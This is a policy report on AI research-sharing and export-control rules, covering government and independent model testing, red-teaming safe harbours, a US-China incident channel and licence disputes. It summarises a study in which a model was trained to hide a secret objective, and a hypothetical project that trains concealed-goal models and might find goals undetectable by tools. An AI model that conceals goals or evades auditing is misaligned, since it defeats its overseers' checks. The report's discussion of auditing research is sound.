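They acknowledge that states in the model cannot choose to disclose, spy or make agreements, and that the decisiveness of the race never changes. For safety research, a more important omission is that precautions in both models only slow a team down. Nobody discovers a way to be equally safe with less delay, and no outsider finds a flaw. The models therefore provide no argument against publishing safety findings, which are the main thing safety researchers produce.

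Other models complicate the case for denial. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state does not use a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version, in which a wider gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. Chip controls that widen the gap could therefore make a rival more reckless when enmity is high.

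Nobody has measured *m* for AI. It is probably higher when progress comes from scaling up known methods, and American and Chinese models are already close, so an official should take the warning about public capabilities seriously. Secrecy can do little about released models, which anyone can test, but it can apply to unreleased ones. Test reports could sensibly publish the flaws and the method promptly, and hold back an unreleased model's scores until its release.

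### Government testing before release

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models from companies that agree to it. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI accepted similar terms in 2024. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the companies supply versions with few or no safeguards, which lets testers see what a model could do if someone removed its refusals. The testers belong to a group called TRAINS, whose members come from agencies including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and NIH. They focus on cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons.

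The government has not published the agreements, so outsiders cannot tell what happens after a bad result. Axios reported in May that some officials wanted to see models first without being able to block them. The executive order of 2 June kept the review voluntary. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that the order let the NSA decide which models are advanced enough to count. The order also called for a clearinghouse for government and industry to find and repair software flaws together. The NSA understands the subject, but it also breaks into foreign computers, so it has an interest in knowing about flaws that nobody has repaired. An agency without that interest, such as CAISI, should share the decision about which models count.

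Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' consent. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with results in areas such as biology and hacking. These reports are a better model for publication than the partly classified framework of August 2026, because other researchers could see what the testers had examined. The institutes don't need a developer's consent to test an open-weight model. CAISI has published a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models, based on nine public benchmarks and one test of its own.

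DeepLearning.AI's article objects that compulsory testing would slow American developers and might help large companies shut out open-source competitors. A month's wait matters when a lead may last only a month, but the government can shorten the delay by testing while the developer runs its own checks. The alternative is to rely on developers' own practices, which Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found very uneven in *Beyond the Binary*. One company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They also note that Meta released its most advanced open models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework.

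### Outside testers and good-faith research

Some developers also give private organisations early access, on terms the developers set. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement. METR reported that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of its report. Readers cannot know what an evaluator left out under such terms, even if the evaluator is honest.

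University researchers mostly get less access. OpenAI and Anthropic offer some of them free credits, which buy the same access any customer has. With these, researchers can study a model's answers but not what happens inside it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only question the model failed. Four teams is a small sample, but the result supports giving some outsiders deeper access.

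The fullest public terms for independent safety evaluation are in the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as leaving users' data alone. They may delay publication of the evaluators' findings for no more than 30 business days, unless disclosure would increase a serious risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

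American law protects researchers less. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime statute for good-faith security research. This policy does not stop companies from suing a researcher or closing an account. It also defines good-faith research as work on security flaws, so it might not cover a study of whether a model lies. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a legal exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, partly because the main obstacles researchers described, such as account closures, did not come from copyright law.

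*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers and that an independent party help decide whose accounts to protect. Companies reasonably worry that attackers would claim to be researchers. Requiring registration before testing would address much of this concern, but it would exclude people who find a flaw by accident. A strategy could adopt the EU's 30-day limit and make the promise not to sue a condition of selling models to the federal government.

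### Safety findings that can cross borders

Researchers can already share published findings in any country. The difficulty is with unpublished information that they share with each other, such as a warning to a Chinese developer or an account of a failed method. No government has published a list of safety information that people may share this way.

BIS has done something similar for technical standards. After it put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, some American engineers stayed out of standards meetings because they did not know whether they could lawfully discuss technology with Huawei's staff. In June 2020 BIS allowed companies to release certain technology to Huawei for the purpose of developing standards. A similar authorisation for AI safety could cover:

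- reports of a flaw to the developer of the affected model, wherever it is based;
- methods and code for inspecting a model's internal activity;
- test procedures, and results for models that are already public;
- descriptions of incidents and of what stopped them.

A list of what researchers could publish without asking permission should leave out unpublished model weights, working instructions for weapons and the scores of unreleased models. Such a list would reassure universities that see interpretability on the government's list of critical technologies.

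Some safety work would help rivals commercially. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as a safety technique and then helped make chatbots a successful product. A list of permitted safety research that excluded all such work would be very short. Helping rivals in this way is tolerable because they read the same published papers anyway, and because an unsafe Chinese model can harm Americans.

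A government could also ask for something in return. In the model in *The IAEA Solution*, a leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can enforce itself, but when the rewards for leading are high, whether it does depends on the size of the gap between the two. Flaw reports are a weak offer in such a deal, because the sender also benefits when the recipient acts on them. A leader would have to offer something the laggard wants more, such as computing power or one of the leader's own methods.

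### The incident channel with China

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The two sides kept chip controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). That was sensible, because a warning system that depends on progress over chips would stop working in a trade dispute, when a warning might matter most.

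After President Xi's state visit that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are closely matched, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

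Only the two governments have access to the channel. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover testing advanced models before deployment and keeping them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Neither government has said what it would publish.

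Both governments have reasons to keep quiet when something goes wrong. An alert about a model that escaped its developer's control reveals that the developer has such a model, which can speed up a close race. It also invites blame. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first emergency. Routine messages about small incidents would help build that habit.

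The nuclear convention on early notification, which governments adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl accident, lists what a notice must contain, such as the accident's time, place and nature. An AI version could require the sender to describe what the system did, whether copies are running elsewhere and what has worked against it, without naming the model's other abilities. The governments could publish a yearly count of alerts. They should also let university and company laboratories submit reports, because these laboratories will often notice a problem before officials do.

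### One project, rule by rule

Suppose a professor in Michigan wants to test whether interpretability tools can detect a model's hidden goals. Her team will retrain copies of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, to pursue a hidden goal, then give them to colleagues who don't know what it is. The team will also look for signs of concealment in a hosted American model. One of her doctoral students is a Chinese citizen, and a partner at a university in Singapore is designing some of the tools. NSF funds the research, and the team uses computing time from NAIRR.

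| Rule | Free | Needs permission | Barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF grant | Working with the student and the partner, once the team discloses its foreign ties | Nothing further | Nothing yet; the planned ban would cover a partner with a post at a listed institution |
| Visa | Nothing | The student's entry to the United States | Entry, if the student has ties to institutions that support China's military-civil fusion policy |
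| Deemed exports | The student's work with published models and with results the team will publish | Showing the student controlled technology, such as a company's unpublished weights | Nothing outright |
| Qwen weights | Downloading, altering and republishing them, within Qwen's own licence | Nothing in the United States | Nothing on a civilian grant |
| Hosted model | Asking questions as a customer | Seeing internal activity, or tests that break the terms of use | False accounts; training a competing model on the answers |
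| NAIRR | Nothing without an award | Computing time, including for the student in Michigan | Logins for the partner in Singapore |
| Chips in Singapore | Renting them from a cloud company | Buying H200s for the partner's laboratory | Nothing outright |
| Publication | Findings, methods and code | Nothing from the government | Nothing, but a sponsor's veto would end the project's fundamental-research status |
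| Reporting a flaw to Alibaba | Details the team will publish | Possibly, details it will never publish | Nothing on a civilian grant |

Beijing's draft export rules would not affect the small Qwen that the team can afford to retrain. If the team wanted to repeat the experiment on a new model above the draft's size limit, Alibaba would first need a licence to release the weights.

The rules differ on what makes a person a risk. Access to NAIRR depends on where a person works, so the Chinese student can use it and the Singaporean partner cannot. BIS licensing depends on where the chips go, so the partner also needs a licence to buy them. If the student goes home to Chengdu for the summer, they lose access to both NAIRR and the hosted model, because American developers do not offer their services in China. The student could still download Qwen there and continue that part of the work.

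Openness can also conflict with caution. The team's most useful result might be a method for training a model whose goals no tool can find. The team would have good reason to withhold that method, despite NAIRR's rule on open results. But if it never publishes the method, it must check whether it needs a licence before sending it to Singapore. It probably would not need one, because few controls cover such information, but a cautious university might stop the email anyway.

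To study the hosted model's answers from the inside, the team might train a small model to imitate them and examine that model. This is distillation, which the developer's terms may forbid, and the team would need written permission. If the team asks for access through NAIRR, the developer will also learn of the plan before the experiment starts.

With Pentagon funding, the team would need a waiver to include the partner if he also held a part-time post at Fudan, and it could not work with Alibaba's engineers to repair a flaw in Qwen.

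## Settling conflicts between agencies and checking the results

The Michigan team needs NSF funding, a State Department visa for its student and possibly a Commerce Department licence for its partner. No single office decides what happens when one agency encourages work that another restricts. The United States does have a formal procedure for settling disagreements over individual export licences.

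### How agencies settle a disputed licence

President Clinton created the procedure by executive order in December 1995. The White House message to Congress gave it two principles. The government must decide every application, or send it to the president, within 90 days, and the State, Defense and Energy departments may review any application. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* sets the time limits:

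1. BIS checks the application and refers it to the other departments within 9 days.
2. They have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal.
3. If they disagree, the chair of an Operating Committee decides within 14 days.
4. A department that objects has 5 days to appeal to a committee of more senior officials, which votes within 11 days.
5. The loser has another 5 days to appeal to a board of department heads, which also has 11 days to vote.
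6. A department that loses there has 5 days to appeal to the president.

These limits add up to 90 days. A department that recommends refusal must give reasons and cite the law, and one that does not respond within 30 days counts as having no objection. Time that BIS spends waiting for the applicant, checking a foreign buyer or seeking assurances from another government does not count toward the limits, so a lawful review can take longer than 90 days.

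Few export license applications are escalated. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired Commerce's Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, estimates in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that about 1% of applications reach the committee and that 5–10% of its decisions go higher. BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, which suggests about 380 disputes a year, with 20 to 40 going higher. The chair is a Commerce civil servant who is supposed to act as a neutral judge and apply the existing rules. A department that dislikes the result should try to get the rules changed. Kim is defending a system she ran, but she concedes that companies learn the decision and few details of the reasoning.

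The procedure has two weaknesses for AI. It is used to decide whether a particular export may go ahead under existing rules, but the big AI disputes are about whether to control something at all. It also gives no vote to the agencies that carry out sharing mandates. NSF and NIH have no seat, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's AI testing centre, may attend but not vote. Commerce can speak for exporters, but no one is responsible for representing university researchers.

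### What happened in 2026

Only Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the June directive to Anthropic. The other departments would have had a formal say only after Anthropic applied for a licence, and by then the models were already off. Commerce acted in one evening and then spent 18 days negotiating an end to the directive.

Officials who disliked the four 2025 proposals against Chinese models stopped them inside the government. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises *New York Times* reporting, describes weeks of renewed debate the next summer among Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Bessent and the White House chief of staff. They considered sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, then backed off after technology companies objected. Dropping the bans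 was probably right, but the government published no decision. A company that had built a product on Kimi K3 could not tell whether the question was closed or postponed until after President Xi's visit.

The Entity List shows a different failure. An interagency committee decides which companies to add. Its rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require a vote within 30 days of the chair circulating a proposal and let a department that loses the vote appeal as far as the president. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported in June that the committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but that Commerce had not published the additions. The appeal process does little for a department that wins a vote if the decision is then not carried out.

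The dispute became public over Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that Treasury, War, State and the trade representative had wanted to list it for months, "but Commerce has the pen". *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Bessent also confronted Lutnick in person, which the Commerce Department denies. President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, 2026). Commerce finally listed Megaspeed and six other firms in late November, according to *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* (Pereira, 2026). They were apparently the first additions in more than 13 months.

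A president may legitimately put avoiding a trade war ahead of export controls. In this case, though, trade diplomacy overrode a denial mandate, and nobody signed a decision to allow it.

The November rule on rented chips ended the deadlock. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but BIS was left to answer comments on it after it had taken effect. Congress will also find it harder to know whom to question. Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, reports that Lutnick has agreed to testify to a Senate committee on 10 December.

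China's commerce and science ministries drafted their controls on AI exports together, so an interest in sharing was at least formally represented. The public had a month to comment, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), and companies could read the exact thresholds before the licence requirements took effect. However, the duty to register took effect immediately, and the public cannot see what the ministries disagreed about.

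| Arrangement | Speed | Consistency | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence procedure | Up to 90 days, more if the clock stops | Good, because officials apply the same rules to each case | Departments give each other reasons; outsiders learn little |
| Letter from one secretary | Hours | Poor, because it covers one company | Clear who decided, but the reasons can stay private |
| Proposals stopped internally | Weeks or months | Poor, because the idea returns when staff change | Nobody signs anything |
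| Rule written by Treasury and the National Security Council | Fast once the White House is involved | Better, because one text applies to everyone | The enforcer is not the author, and comments come afterwards |
| China's joint draft | A month for comments, then no clear deadline | Good on paper, because both ministries issue one list | The public sees the draft but not how officials weigh the comments |

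A strategy could extend the licence procedure to decisions about what to control. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) proposed something similar for export controls generally, a presidential directive that would set out the agencies' roles and a fast way to resolve disputes. For AI, the National Security Council could chair the committee, and NSF and the White House science office could vote alongside the four departments that handle licences. More members would mean more disagreements, so the committee should decide by majority. A decision to list a company would take effect after 30 days unless the president signed an objection, so a president could still put trade first, but only in writing. A secretary could still act alone in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 30 days unless the committee confirmed it.

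Congress can check decisions afterwards. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that on 19 November Mast used a power in the export-control statute to publish licence application information on Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips for China. The disclosure depended on one chairman taking an interest after a scandal. Each quarter, Commerce could publish the number of chips it has approved for each country without naming the buyers.

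### What secrecy has cost and bought

Three historical cases come with numbers, and each resembles a different part of AI policy.

In the Second World War the US Patent Office put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, mostly in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An inventor under an order could not disclose the invention or seek a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders at once when the war ended. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Daniel Gross, 2023) uses this change to compare inventions and fields that had been under orders with others that had not. Secrecy reduced the number of later inventions that built on the hidden ones and held back the hidden inventions' commercial use. Companies that had received orders moved their patenting into other fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960. But the orders seem to have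 kept sensitive technology out of public view.

The study supports the view that a government can keep specific inventions secret for a few years, but that the harm lasts long afterwards. The harm would probably be greater in AI, because five years covers several generations of models and an invention hidden that long would be obsolete on release. The benefits would probably be smaller, because Chinese laboratories now publish strong methods that American competitors can read, whereas wartime inventors had few such rivals abroad. Secrecy orders on patent applications would also miss many of the best methods, because AI companies keep them as trade secrets and never apply for patents.

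The First World War provides evidence of how losing access to foreign research affects scientists. From 1914, Allied scientists and those of Germany and its partners were largely cut off from each other's work, and after the war the Allies kept scientists from the defeated countries out of international bodies and conferences until the mid-1920s. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, compares scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from the other side with those whose fields had relied on leading research from home. The first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The drop was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied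 on the top 3%.

War disrupts science in many other ways, but the two groups lived through the same war, often in the same country, so comparing them removes much of that effect. The finding applies only partly to AI, because researchers can now download foreign papers in seconds and no current American rule stops them. A closer parallel is the research that leading companies no longer publish, which neither rivals nor university scientists in the companies' own country can read. If the very best work matters most, that loss is larger than the number of missing papers suggests. The study also gives some support for denying a rival access to the best research, since doing so does slow the rival down. But it hurts both sides, and the side with less leading research of its own loses more. In AI, the United States can no longer assume that side would always be China.

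The third case concerns exports of commercial satellites. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and American engineers helped investigate the failure. Congress feared that their advice would improve Chinese missiles, so it moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's arms list, effective March 1999. After that, even a sale to a close ally needed an arms licence. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body that wanted the change reversed, put the American share of the commercial satellite market at 83% on average before the move and 50% in the years after. The French company Alcatel began selling satellites it advertised as free of American arms-controlled parts, and China launched some of them.

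The controls were only one cause of the 33-point fall. American companies had launched large groups of satellites during the boom of the late 1990s, the telecoms crash then cut orders, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. Nobody can say how much of the fall would have happened without the change in the law. The change did stop American satellites from going up on Chinese rockets, which was part of its purpose. But most commercial satellites stayed on the arms list until November 2014, more than 15 years later, because the president could not move them back until Congress changed the law again.

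This case applies well to hosted models and to chip sales in friendly countries, where customers can switch to another supplier, as Sakana invited them to do after the June shutdown. It applies less well to the most advanced chips, because there is no equivalent of Alcatel yet, though Huawei is trying to become one.

### What to measure

The Congressional Research Service (2018) listed concerns about the American system, including the lack of systematic ways to judge whether export controls work. Controls are hard to judge because officials rarely write down what each one should achieve, so almost any later result can look like success. Each new control should come with a forecast that somebody can check. For the November rule on rented chips, officials could have predicted how many foreign data centres would apply for a licence before the grace period ends.

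The table lists measures for the strategy as a whole.

| What to measure | Sign that denial is defeating sharing | Sign that sharing is defeating denial |
|---|---|---|
| Months for Chinese models to match American ones on a given ability | Restrictions multiply but the gap stays the same | Chinese models catch up within weeks of each American open release |
| Months for open models to match closed ones | Universities have no model near the frontier to study | Dangerous abilities reach open models before defenders have used them |
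| Waits for export licences, by country and type of buyer | Allied institutes wait as long as suspect companies | Officials approve nearly every sale to a rival and inspect few of them |
| Researchers who apply, stay or leave | Foreign applications fall and teams drop foreign members | Audits keep finding hidden posts at listed institutions |
| Safety findings withheld, who asked, and for how long | Flaw reports wait for legal advice while the flaw remains | Funded papers include working attack instructions |

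Any of these can move for other reasons, so a bad reading should start an inquiry, not change a rule by itself.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. An average over three years can hide a gap that has recently closed, and Kimi K3 came out after both estimates. Now that the best open models are Chinese, the open–closed and Chinese–American gaps are nearly the same. Officials should track the gap separately for hacking, biology and general ability, because a model can be close on one and far behind on another. They can also use the open–closed gap to estimate how long defenders will have a hosted model before attackers can download an equally capable one.

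Some people think these gaps are the wrong measure. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* would judge a strategy by whether allies adopt American standards and whether the best engineers still want to work in the United States. It reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. The essay concedes that downloads are not the same as products or revenue, but adoption is still worth tracking, especially for a government that defends open models because they spread its influence.

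The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) cites official figures that licences took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023 but still within the 90-day limit. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, however, 56% of the exporters surveyed reported average waits of more than 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with complaints were probably more likely to respond.

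The two sets of figures may also measure different things. An average of completed applications leaves out those still waiting. If BIS decides 90 applications in 30 days each and leaves ten undecided for a year, its average is 30 days. In a July letter, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports that officials are holding routine applications indefinitely, and says that Commerce has lost about 20% of its staff. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would require reports of average and median times by country and type of item, counted from the day the company applies to the day it hears back. That would be a big improvement, but the reports should also give the age of every pending application. A separate bill, described in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*, would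 require an outside audit of the process.

For AI, the most useful figure would be how long universities and government testing institutes in friendly countries wait for a license. If they wait at least as long as an unknown trading company, BIS is probably not sorting its cases by risk. Officials should also count the companies that the Entity List committee has approved for listing but Commerce has not published.

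The studies of the China Initiative show why agencies should count people who never came as well as those who left. NSF already sponsors an annual survey that asks new doctoral graduates whether they plan to stay in the United States. Agencies could also count foreign applicants to funded AI programmes, visa refusals by field, and foreign partners whom universities removed from projects when no rule required it.

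**Safety findings.** No agency keeps a public count of the safety results that officials, sponsors or companies have asked researchers to withhold. Such a count could give each result's general subject, who requested the restriction, and when it ends. A total of zero would not be reassuring, since it might mean that researchers had stopped asking. A short anonymous survey of safety researchers would help show whether they are avoiding certain subjects or foreign colleagues.

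### Expiry and review dates

Controls stay in place after the reasons for them are gone because officials must make an effort and risk blame to remove them, but not to keep them. BIS's licensing rules still give a reviewing role to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which closed in 1999. Morrison Foerster notes that the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights stayed in the regulations until November 2026, 18 months after the government stopped enforcing the rule.

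Classification rules offer a better way to end secrecy. Obama's executive order told officials to set a date or event for declassification when they classify something, and made ten years the usual limit if they cannot name an earlier one. Ten years is far too long for an AI finding, but the method is sound because secrecy ends unless somebody acts to extend it.

Expiry dates can also fail to end controls. In January 2020 BIS put a one-year control on software that trains AI to recognise objects in aerial images, then renewed it repeatedly. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind dual-use controls, lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a new law in 2018. An agency that wants to renew a control should therefore have to publish the original forecast, what actually happened, and its reasons for continuing, and a different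 agency should check them.

How long a restriction should last depends on how quickly the facts change. An emergency order on a hosted model should last 30 days. Limits on chip performance and model size should last a year, because both the chips and the training methods will have changed by then. A ban on working with a named institution could last two years, after which the agency would need fresh evidence to renew it. Restrictions on the most dangerous pathogen data may need no fixed end, but somebody should still review them every few years.

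Sharing rules need review dates too. An agency that encourages open release should review its rules before the scheduled date when an open model first passes a set score on a test of hacking or biology, or when a published model is used in a serious attack. The agency can then decide whether to delay the next model's release.
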